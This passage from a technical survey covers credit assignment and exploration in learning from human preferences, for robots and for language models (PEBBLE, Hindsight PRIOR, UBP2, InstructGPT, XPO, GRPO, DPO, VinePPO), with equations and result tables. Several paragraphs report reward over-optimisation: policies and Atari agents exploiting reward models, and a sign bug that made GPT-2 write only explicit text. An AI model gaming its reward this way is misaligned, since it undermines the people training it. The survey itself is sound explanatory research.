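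Kim and colleagues tested the method on human preferences, which they supplied themselves. They made between 100 and 1,000 comparisons for each task, which took ten minutes or less in most tasks and one to two hours in the others. The agents learned from stored trajectories and did not explore, so the experiment nearly isolates credit assignment. The table gives average scores over eight runs for agents trained on the benchmark's own reward and on three kinds of reward model. Robot-arm scores are success rates in percent, and the others are on a scale where an expert scores 100.

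| Tasks | Benchmark's reward | Standard reward model | Reward model with memory, equal weights | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 59 | 20 | 24 | 49 |
| Hopping and walking | 84 | 62 | 71 | 84 |
| Robot arm | 79 | 73 | 69 | 75 |

The gain was large in the mazes, where success depends on a few decisive turns, and small for the robot arm. Memory with equal weights helped only a little in the mazes, which suggests that much of the gain came from the importance weights, although the two models also used different kinds of network. In one successful maze clip, the weight peaked as the robot turned towards the goal. Memory mattered more in another test, in which the hopper learned to do two backflips in a single jump from 300 comparisons. The standard reward model failed there because its input is a single moment, which doesn't show how many rotations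 the robot has already completed.

When Kim and colleagues replaced their own preferences with those of a simulated judge, the standard reward model did considerably better in some of the easier tasks. The simulated judge often disagreed with the human one. In one maze comparison, the human judge considered which way the robot was heading, but the simulated judge did not. This kind of simulated judge bases its choices on summed reward, as the standard formula assumes. Experiments that rely on one therefore leave out part of the credit assignment problem that real judges create. This weakens most of the evidence for PEBBLE and all of the evidence for RUNE.

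Verma and Metcalf's method, Hindsight PRIOR, uses evidence from outside the comparisons to estimate which steps matter. It trains a world model, a network that predicts the next state of the environment from the preceding states and actions. This network is also a transformer, so attention weights determine how much each prediction draws on each earlier step. Verma and Metcalf use the average attention on a step, $\alpha_t$, to measure its importance. They reason that people judging a clip attend to the moments that best summarise what happened, and that the rest of the clip could be predicted from those moments.

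For every clip, the method adds up the predicted rewards to get a total $\hat G$ and redistributes that total according to attention. The reward model then trains on

$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda \, \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\hat r_t - \alpha_t \hat G\right)^2$$

where $L_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual loss on the comparisons, $T$ is the length of the clip and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. If the predicted total is 10 and a step has 30% of the attention, the added term pulls that step's reward towards 3. This term cannot separate good clips from bad ones. As long as the attention weights add up to 1, rewards of $\hat r_t = c\,\alpha_t$ satisfy it perfectly for any constant $c$, including zero and negative numbers. When Verma and Metcalf made $\lambda$ so large that the comparisons hardly counted, the agent learned nothing.

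With a sensible $\lambda$ and a simulated judge, Hindsight PRIOR averaged 0.66 in Meta-World and 0.59 in the locomotion tasks, compared with 0.56 and 0.48 for PEBBLE. In one door-opening task, it reached a 100% success rate after about 350,000 steps instead of 550,000. In a window-opening task, it did better with 20% of the comparisons wrong than PEBBLE did with none wrong.

The most useful result for credit assignment comes from a control experiment in which Verma and Metcalf divided each clip's total predicted reward equally among its steps. This did about as well as PEBBLE and sometimes slightly better, so most of Hindsight PRIOR's gain over PEBBLE depended on which steps got the credit. Another control, which taught the reward model about the environment's dynamics without redistributing reward, beat PEBBLE but not Hindsight PRIOR.

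Even so, the steps that help predict what happens next are not always the ones the judge cares about. If a robot arm passes within a centimetre of someone's face, its later movements may be the same as if it had kept its distance, so a world model would probably give that moment little weight. Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that they assume the predictive steps are also the ones that matter to the judge, and that different people may find different states important. They did not test this assumption with human judges.

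### Planning under uncertainty

*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, June 2026) introduced a method that plans exploration in advance. The agent uses learned models to predict where different sequences of actions would lead, then chooses a sequence expected to yield high reward, useful information or both. With PEBBLE and RUNE, the agent gets its bonus only after it has reached an interesting state.

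The method trains several copies of three models. One predicts the reward, one predicts the next state, and one predicts the long-term value of an action. For each imagined sequence of $H$ steps, the planner computes

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \left( \mu^r_t + \lambda_r \sigma^r_t + \lambda_d \sigma^d_t \right) + \gamma^H \left( \mu^q_H + \lambda_q \sigma^q_H \right)$$

Each $\mu$ is the average prediction of the copies, and each $\sigma$ measures their uncertainty. The superscripts $r$, $d$ and $q$ stand for reward, dynamics and value, and the algorithm adjusts the three $\lambda$ coefficients during training. The score is optimistic because uncertainty raises it. For example, if the robot does not know what pulling a handle will do, that counts in favour of pulling it. The robot carries out only the first action of the best sequence, then plans again from the new state. The algorithm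 also chooses comparisons optimistically, asking the judge about clips whose predicted reward is both high and uncertain. Once it has used up its comparisons, the robot stops planning and follows an ordinary learned policy.

Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten Meta-World tasks with a simulated judge. They averaged success rates over all of training, so methods that learned early scored higher. UBP2 averaged 76%, compared with 61% for RUNE and 63% for a version of UBP2 that planned without optimism, so most of the gain came from optimism rather than from planning alone. The methods scored similarly on easy tasks such as closing a door, but UBP2 led by much more on harder ones, with 78% against RUNE's 36% at opening a drawer and 30% against 5% at using a hammer.

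They also switched off the parts of the method one at a time. Without the bonus for uncertain rewards, which is the idea behind RUNE, the average fell only from 76.1% to 75.5%. It fell to 69.8% without the bonus for uncertain dynamics and to 69.3% without the optimistic choice of comparisons. That choice also uses uncertainty about the reward, so information about the judge's preferences still matters, but it seems more useful for deciding what to ask her than where to send the robot. This conclusion is tentative because the effect of removing each part varies a good deal between tasks, and the tests used only five runs each.

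UBP2 starts without demonstrations, earlier experience or pretrained models. Nabail and colleagues present this as a more realistic test of how much an agent can learn from limited feedback. They contrast it with methods that start with a reward model trained on similar tasks, or with human demonstrations and a pretrained model of the environment. In PEBBLE's practice phase, the robot gains experience only in the environment where it will be trained. These experiments therefore do not show how much of the difficulty would remain for a vision-language-action model, a robot policy pretrained on images, text and recorded robot movements. Such a model might make sensible attempts at a task before the first comparison.

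## Why did pretrained language models need so little exploration?

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, so its first summary may be poor but will usually be recognisable as a summary. Robots that start from random parameters have no comparable ability, and PEBBLE tried to give them some through a phase of practice without human feedback.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and only one 20-token answer is acceptable. A model that picked tokens uniformly at random would produce that answer with probability $50{,}000^{-20}$, or about $10^{-94}$. Even if a trillion trillion answers were acceptable, the probability would only rise to about $10^{-70}$. But if one in ten samples from a pretrained model is acceptable, a batch of 64 includes at least one acceptable answer with probability $1 - 0.9^{64}$, or 99.9%, so the judge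 nearly always has an acceptable answer to choose.

The second calculation assumes that the model succeeds one time in ten on the prompt being sampled. A model that always succeeds on a tenth of its prompts and never on the rest has the same average success rate, but drawing 64 samples per prompt from it is no better than drawing one.

A model that writes a single reply also has no unfamiliar environment to explore, because choosing a token only adds that token to the text. A robot, by contrast, has to find out what its movements do.

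### From GPT-2 to InstructGPT

Three OpenAI projects, all co-authored by Christiano, took the 2017 method from control to text. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used larger models and concentrated on Reddit summaries of fewer than 48 tokens. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, moved to general requests and produced InstructGPT.

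| Work | Largest model | Policy at the start of reinforcement learning | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 774 million parameters | Pretrained model in most runs | 5,000 for style and 60,000 for summaries, each picking the best of four |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 6.7 billion parameters | Model fine-tuned on human-written summaries | 64,832 comparisons of two summaries |
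| Ouyang and colleagues | 175 billion parameters | Model fine-tuned on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts | Rankings of 4 to 9 responses for each of 33,000 prompts |

A little feedback produced strong results. With 5,000 judgments, people preferred the trained GPT-2's cheerful continuations to the original model's 88% of the time, and 20,000 judgments brought no clear improvement. Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

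None of the three projects gave the policy a bonus for novelty or for uncertainty about the judge. Christiano and colleagues had wanted more exploration in their robotics tasks. Ziegler and colleagues instead lowered their model's temperature, making its choice of each token less random, because this gave better samples.

The judges also saw mostly text that the starting model could have written. Most of the comparisons for InstructGPT came from models that had only had supervised training. For the style tasks, judgments of the original GPT-2's text worked as well as judgments collected throughout training. A pretrained model sometimes writes a cheerful sentence by chance. Early comparisons had not been enough in Pong, where an untrained player hardly ever wins a point.

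Collecting new judgments as the policy changed mattered more for summaries. Ziegler and colleagues found that people preferred the summaries of a policy trained this way to those of a policy trained only on judgments of the original model, by roughly two to one. Even the better policy mostly copied, taking 71% of the sentences in its summaries of Reddit posts, and 98% in its summaries of news articles, directly from the source. Ziegler and colleagues explain that the original model sometimes copied and that its copied summaries were accurate, so training reinforced copying. The policy had found a behaviour that its judges liked among those it already had, and they preferred its summaries to human-written ones by a wide margin.

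### Reward with a penalty for distance

All three projects trained the policy on the reward model's score minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the model from which reinforcement learning started. The penalty is based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y$, the objective is

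$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of distance. Stiennon and colleagues describe the penalty as an entropy bonus that encourages the policy to explore. Splitting the logarithm shows how far that is true:

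$$-\beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \, \mathrm{Entropy}(\pi) + \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

The first term does reward variety, but the second penalizes any response that the reference policy would be unlikely to produce. Together they keep the policy varied within the range of its starting model and discourage it from going outside it.

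The best policy under this objective has a simple form, which Ziegler and colleagues used to check how close their training came to the optimum:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for $r$ and substitute the result into the objective. For a given prompt, everything collapses to

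$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$.

The optimal policy therefore multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Ziegler and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 for news summaries and scaled the reward to have a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's outputs. With those settings, a reward advantage of one standard deviation multiplies a response's odds against another by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the original model produces a response once in a million samples, and its reward is one standard deviation above that of every other response, the optimal policy produces it about 2% of the time. With an advantage of two standard deviations, it does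 so 99.8% of the time. But a response with probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward, and one that starts at $10^{-94}$ remains negligibly likely after any realistic multiplication.

The formula gives the optimal policy, but training may not find it. Suppose the optimal policy writes the one-in-a-million response 99.8% of the time. If training draws a thousand samples for that prompt from the reference policy, there is only a 0.1% chance that the response appears among them, so training will almost certainly have no example of it to reinforce.

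Training is not limited to the reference policy's samples, however, because every update changes what the policy will write next. Ziegler and colleagues tried to estimate the highest attainable reward in a sentiment task by drawing continuations from the original model and weighting them by $e^{r/\beta}$. For policies far from the original, this required too many samples to be practical, yet their trained policies kept earning more reward at those distances. A slightly more cheerful policy writes some continuations that are more cheerful still, so training can reach in small steps what it would never have found in one jump. This works when intermediate responses earn intermediate rewards, as they do for cheerfulness, but it would not help with a proof that earns no reward until its last line is right.

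The reward model also limited how far a policy could usefully explore. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies at various distances from the reference policy and asked people to judge the summaries. The summaries improved at short distances. Further out, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries got worse as predicted reward rose. Ouyang and colleagues justify the penalty for moving away from the reference policy as a way to limit this over-optimisation. A policy that explored far from its starting point would have produced text that the reward model could not score reliably, much as the Atari agents exploited frozen reward models. The penalty was therefore needed even where more exploration might have found better responses.

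An accident in Ziegler and colleagues' work shows how much a pretrained model can already do. A bug reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced gibberish, but it also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, which kept the text natural. The judges had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so overnight the model learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening passage was. No one had to teach it how, because the starting policy already gave such text some probability, which the reversed reward then increased.

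### What poor coverage costs

In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025), Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi study how much the starting model matters. They measure its coverage with the coefficient

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

which is the largest factor by which the optimal policy raises the probability of any response. A high coefficient means poor coverage. In the example with the two-unit advantage it is about a million, roughly the number of samples one would expect to draw before the good response turned up by chance. It can never exceed $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the range of the reward, because the optimal policy cannot multiply any probability by more than that.

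Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, had already shown that ordinary sampling can fail badly when coverage is poor. Their example has only two possible responses, and the starting policy almost never gives the better one. They analyse an online version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In each round, a judge compares two responses from the current policy. They prove that for up to $\frac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, there is a fixed probability that every policy trained so far falls short of the best objective value by at least $\frac{1}{8}$. With $\beta = 0.01$, that is about 134,000 rounds. A single comparison of the two different responses could have identified the better one, but nearly all the pairs consist of the same bad response twice.

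Their algorithm, XPO, makes the policy look elsewhere. In each round, the judge compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy. Training then minimises the usual DPO loss plus one extra term:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i)$$

The $\tilde y_i$ are the responses from the reference policy, and $\alpha$ is a positive weight. The extra term gets smaller as the policy gives those responses less probability. The policy can move that probability to responses that no comparison has yet counted against. It may find a good new response this way, and if the response is bad, the next comparison lowers its probability. UBP2's planner used the same optimism under uncertainty, but XPO needs no separate estimate of the uncertainty.

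Xie and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons XPO needs depends on how well the best possible sampling distribution would cover the responses of all candidate policies, not on how well the reference policy covers them. In the example with two responses, choosing between them at random would cover both, so the obstacle disappears. The bound on the number of comparisons still grows exponentially with the range of the reward, which they regard as inherent in the Bradley-Terry model. In a preliminary experiment, XPO performed as well as versions of DPO that don't explore deliberately, and it used significantly less preference data.

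This guarantee limits only the number of comparisons, not the work of finding a good response, so the starting model can still matter. Nobody knows how to solve XPO's optimisation problem efficiently in general, even for simple policies. Foster and colleagues therefore count the feedback an algorithm requests separately from the samples it draws from the model. They consider a case where one good response is hidden among a vast number of others, and the algorithm may sample from the reference policy or any other policy in the class it is training. They prove that when the model has enough adjustable parameters, any such algorithm must, in the worst case, either request an infeasible amount of feedback or draw many samples. The feedback requests would number at least an eighth of the possible responses. Otherwise, the number of samples must grow in proportion to the coverage coefficient, up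 to a ceiling exponential in $1/\beta$.

The SpannerSampling algorithm keeps the amount of feedback low. It first draws many pairs of responses from the reference policy and asks for feedback on a pair only if the two differ in a way that earlier feedback does not cover. It then fits a reward model and uses it to filter further samples from the reference policy, requesting more feedback as it goes. If coverage becomes ten times worse, the algorithm needs about ten times as many samples but, apart from minor factors, no more feedback. The finished policy still takes a lot of computation to use, because each answer can require about as many samples as the coverage coefficient.

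Exploring one token at a time can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose a good 20-token answer needs the right choice at every token, and the reference policy makes each choice correctly half the time. The whole answer then appears about once in a million samples, but each choice takes only a few attempts. Foster and colleagues prove that token-level coverage can replace coverage of whole answers if the algorithm can return to any point in the text and try again, and if the value of each continuation has a sufficiently simple form. Returning to a point is easy with text because it only requires giving the model the text up to that point again.

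These results apply to simplified models, roughly language models in which only the last layer can change, and the lower bound describes a worst case. A task like writing cheerfully, where small improvements lead to larger ones, should be much easier than finding a single hidden response. Foster and colleagues cite several studies in which pretrained models covered the tasks of interest well. The theory explains why the early projects could do without exploration methods. Their starting models often wrote acceptable answers, so ordinary sampling could find them with little computation.

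### Choosing which responses to compare

Once acceptable responses are easy to find, the judge's attention is the scarce resource. Stiennon and colleagues used thousands of hours of paid labelling to build their training data, and doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1%. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues had suggested using methods that pick informative examples to choose which responses to label, although their own judges compared ordinary samples. InstructGPT saved effort by having judges rank responses. Ranking nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons, and the judge reads the prompt only once, but the responses still come from ordinary sampling.

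*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it helps to choose which responses are compared. For each prompt, Gemini Nano, a small Google model, wrote 100 candidate responses, and an algorithm picked two of them. A simulated judge, based on the larger Gemini Pro and fitted to human preference data, then chose between the two. The researchers updated the reward model on the results so far after every 32 comparisons. To measure success, they had Nano write 100 responses to each new prompt, took the one with the highest predicted reward, and checked how often the simulated judge preferred it to a single ordinary response from Nano.

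They compared four ways to pick a pair:

- Passive exploration takes two random samples, which is the usual practice.
- Boltzmann exploration favours responses with high predicted reward.
- Infomax picks the pair for which the judge's verdict is most uncertain.
- Double Thompson sampling draws two reward functions at random from those that fit the comparisons so far, and picks the favourite response of each.

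Infomax and double Thompson sampling need a reward model that includes a measure of uncertainty. Dwaracherla and colleagues use a network with an extra random input, each value of which gives a different plausible reward function. If nearly all of these functions give a response a low reward, double Thompson sampling will rarely select it for the judge to compare. Infomax may still select it, because it can be unclear which of two poor responses the judge would prefer.

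Double Thompson sampling reached high win rates with far fewer comparisons than passive exploration, and it outperformed the other two methods. Its lead over infomax suggests that questions should be chosen to help identify the best responses, not just to gain information of any kind. But, as in much of the robotics work, the simulated judge followed the same formula as the reward models. The experiment also left out policy training, which could have changed what the model wrote.

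The experiment therefore explored the judge's preferences without trying to widen the model's range of responses. Dwaracherla and colleagues hope that such methods could bring superhuman ingenuity perhaps decades sooner, and imagine a model that produces millions or billions of ideas, one of them ingenious. If one idea in a million is ingenious, a set of 100 candidates has a 0.01% chance of including one, and asking the judge better questions cannot make up for that. SpannerSampling extends the same approach to such rare ideas by drawing many more candidates while asking for little feedback, but it needs more computation the rarer those ideas are.

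The early language projects hardly had to search for acceptable behaviour. They still had to find out what the judges preferred, but mostly made little effort to direct that search. The number of judgments that better-chosen comparisons would have saved probably varied by task. In the style tasks, 5,000 judgments were enough, so there was little left to save. In summarisation, people preferred the policy trained on comparisons of its own recent outputs, so it mattered which responses the judges saw.

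The researchers' preparation and choice of tasks also reduced the need for exploration. Stiennon's and Ouyang's teams first trained their models to imitate human-written answers. Expert play had served the same purpose for the Atari agents. All three projects chose tasks that a pretrained model could already do some of the time. Their success is therefore weak evidence about tasks where acceptable answers almost never appear, and researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning can add solutions that a pretrained model would not find even in many attempts.

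## Why could a whole response be scored as one action?

A model makes 40 choices to write a 40-token summary, but the projects that trained GPT-2 and InstructGPT scored each summary or reply as a whole. Researchers describe this training in two ways. In the token-level description, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, each new token is an action, and the reward arrives after the last token. In the other description, the training is a contextual bandit, a decision problem with a single step. The prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the score is the reward. Credit doesn't have to be divided among actions in this description because there is only one.

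### What equal credit does to the gradient

The probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. Let $R$ be the score and $b$ a baseline, an amount that training subtracts from the score and that does not depend on the response. The policy gradient for the single action is then

$$(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t (R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

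where $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. The right-hand side is the token-level gradient with the same advantage for every token. Treating a response as one action therefore means giving all its tokens equal credit, whether or not they earned it.

This does less harm than one might expect. Suppose the model chooses between "big" and "large" at some point, and the choice has no effect on the score. Averaged over the model's choices $a$, the contribution of that token is

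$$(\mathbb{E}[R]-b)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a) = (\mathbb{E}[R]-b)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a) = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. In any one sample, training pushes the word that happened to come up, but over many samples the pushes cancel. Equal credit gives the right gradient on average and adds noise to it. The variance of that noise grows roughly in proportion to the number of irrelevant tokens, so it matters less when responses are short.

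The one-step description also suits text because each token only extends the text, and nothing outside the model intervenes before the response ends. Choosing 40 tokens in turn therefore amounts to choosing one 40-token text. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) uses this argument to reduce the problem to a bandit. Some luck remains because the model samples its own later tokens at random. A response can set up a calculation correctly and then make an arithmetic error, and giving every token equal credit penalises the correct setup too.

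### Doing without a critic

The early language projects mixed the two descriptions. Their reward models scored whole responses, but they trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which estimates an advantage for each token. PPO uses a critic to predict the final score from every point in the text. It then combines the critic's predictions into

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

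where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how far to rely on the critic. Suppose the critic predicts a score of 0.4 before a token and 0.7 after it, but the response ends with a score of 0. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$, the token's advantage is the change in the prediction, +0.3. With $\lambda = 1$, it is the final score minus the earlier prediction, −0.4. The first figure is wrong if the critic is wrong, and the second includes the luck of everything that came later.

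PPO also limits how far one batch of samples can move the policy. If $\rho_t$ is a token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability when the model sampled it, PPO maximises

$$\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage by more than 20% brings no further gain. Researchers developed these precautions for agents that start from random behaviour, because a noisy update can wreck such an agent's policy.

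Ahmadian and colleagues argue that a pretrained model needs much less protection. After pretraining and fine-tuning, most of the probability is on a few tokens, although the vocabulary has tens of thousands. An undeserved advantage barely moves a token that is already very likely. A language model turns a raw score for each token into a probability $p$, and the derivative of $\log p$ with respect to that token's own score is $1-p$. This derivative is 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99, compared with almost 1 for a token picked at random from the whole vocabulary.

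They tested the argument by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogue with four values of $\lambda$. The reward rose as $\lambda$ approached 1, so relying more on the critic lowered the reward. PPO's limit took effect less than 5% of the time, and removing it slightly improved performance.

They then compared PPO with simpler methods. One was REINFORCE on the whole response, with the average of all earlier rewards as its baseline. Another was REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which samples $k$ responses to the same prompt and compares each with the average of the others:

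$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j$$

The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response to a reference response from the dataset or its fine-tuned model. Token-level REINFORCE in the second row is PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and no limit on updates, so it still has a learned baseline for each token. Pythia and Llama are families of openly available models.

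| Method | Reddit summaries | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Token-level REINFORCE | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| Whole-response REINFORCE | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, 2 samples | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, 4 samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

The most useful comparison is between the second and third rows, because those methods differ mainly in whether they treat partial responses as separate states, and doing so brought no improvement. PPO's very low score in the last column is weaker evidence. That model's replies averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 39 to 104 for the other Llama models, which suggests that something went wrong with the run. At these lengths, a learned critic wasn't worth using, but the experiment could not show how well an accurate one would have done.

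### A worked example of GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* introduced a similar method for mathematics, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaces the critic with the average reward of a group of answers to the same question. For answer $i$ in a group of $G$, the advantage of every token is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the model answers a question eight times, and a checker gives two correct answers a reward of 1 and six wrong ones a reward of 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Every token in the correct answers gets an advantage of $0.75/0.43$, or about 1.73, and every token in the wrong answers gets about −0.58. If one of the wrong answers contained nine sound steps and a misplaced minus sign, all ten steps get −0.58.

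Leave-one-out would give 0.86 and −0.29 for the same rewards, because the two methods differ only in scale. Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. If only one of the eight answers is correct, its tokens get an advantage of 2.65. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero, as in the ten-move task.

Scoring a whole response as one action is attractive mainly because it saves memory by removing the critic. PPO can require four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the critic. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that the critic is typically as large as the policy. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) adds that a critic is hard to train when only the last token receives a reward. GRPO, which has no critic, also produced substantial gains, raising the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath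 model from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

### DPO and its token-level reading

Direct preference optimisation goes further and removes the reward model as well. Solved for the reward, the formula for the optimal policy under the KL penalty becomes $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. In a comparison between a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, both have the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel in the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

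$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) reports that DPO, with almost no hyperparameter tuning, gave results similar to or better than those of PPO-based methods. Like RLOO and GRPO, DPO treats the whole response as one action.

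Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that the same loss also has a token-level reading. The logarithm of a response's probability ratio is a sum of the ratios for its tokens, and for the optimal policy each of these equals

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

where $V^*$ is the value of a state under the optimal policy, including the KL penalty. The right-hand side is the optimal advantage of the token. When the terms are added up over a response, each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Only the total reward and the value of the prompt remain, and the latter cancels between the two responses. Training on whole-response comparisons can therefore, in principle, produce a policy whose token probabilities contain the right credit for each token. Knox and colleagues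 had found that a reward model can likewise end up learning the optimal advantage, when judges go by regret.

Rafailov and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries. They took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and changed the salary offer from 38k to 250k and "entry level" to "management". The probability ratios changed mainly at the altered words. They call this evidence qualitative and ask for larger tests. A wrong salary is also an easy error to locate because it visibly contradicts the post.

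The theory describes the policy that training aims for, but a single comparison still pushes all the tokens of the preferred response equally, just as it pushes all the steps of a preferred clip equally when used to train a reward model. If the two responses begin with identical words, the pushes on those words cancel exactly. After the responses first differ, only variation across many comparisons can distinguish the decisive token from its neighbours.

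### Spreading the score over the tokens

A reward model that outputs one number for a response may also contain information about which tokens deserve credit. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) takes this information from the attention weights in the reward model's last layer, which determine how much each token contributes to the final computation. If a response scores 10 and 30% of the attention is on one token, that token gets a reward of 3 as soon as the policy writes it. The weights add up to 1, so each complete response keeps its total reward and the best policy does not change. But later tokens no longer get credit for those 3 points, because the policy gradient credits a token only with rewards that come after it.

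They compared this with the usual single reward at the end and with splitting the reward equally among all tokens. The table shows the average total reward during training.

| Task and policy | Reward at the end | Equal shares | Shares by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Reddit summaries, 6-billion-parameter GPT-J | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue, 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

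In dialogue, an automatic judge preferred responses from the model trained with attention shares over those from the ordinary model 69% of the time. But equal shares, which contain no information about which tokens mattered, account for most of the gain in reward on that task. The attention weights made a large difference only in the film reviews. Much of the benefit probably came from giving rewards earlier in the response, which made the critic's predictions more accurate.

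Chan and colleagues also varied the length of the film reviews from 20–30 tokens to 140–160. With longer reviews, training on a single final reward became unstable and often lost a good policy it had already found. Training with equal shares or attention shares remained stable. They did little tuning, so better settings might have stabilized training on a single final reward too. Still, the instability appeared in reviews far shorter than the responses of later reasoning models.

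Attention is also a doubtful measure of credit. All the token rewards have the same sign as the total, so a false claim in a good answer gets a positive reward if the model attends to it. *SCAR* (2025) instead uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result. The rule adds the parts of a text in every possible order and averages how much each part changes the score. If an empty response scores 0, part A alone 2, part B alone 4 and both together 10, then A adds 2 when it comes first and 6 when it comes second. A's share is the average, 4, and B's is 6. A harmful part can get a negative share, but the reward model has to score incomplete texts, which it may do badly.

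### What accurate credit was worth

The success of methods without a critic might mean that credit assignment hardly matters for language models, or that critics had been so poor that removing them did no harm. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish these explanations in *VinePPO*. They trained two models, RhoMath with 1.1 billion parameters and DeepSeekMath with 7 billion, on GSM8K and MATH, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer.

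To measure the true value of a partial solution, the researchers gave the text back to the model, let it finish 256 times, and counted how often it succeeded. A robot in the real world can't return to the middle of an attempt like this. Most steps made little or no difference to the chance of success. In one solution about the lowest or highest point of a parabola, the two steps that completed the square raised the chance by 0.2 and 0.5, and the other six steps changed nothing.

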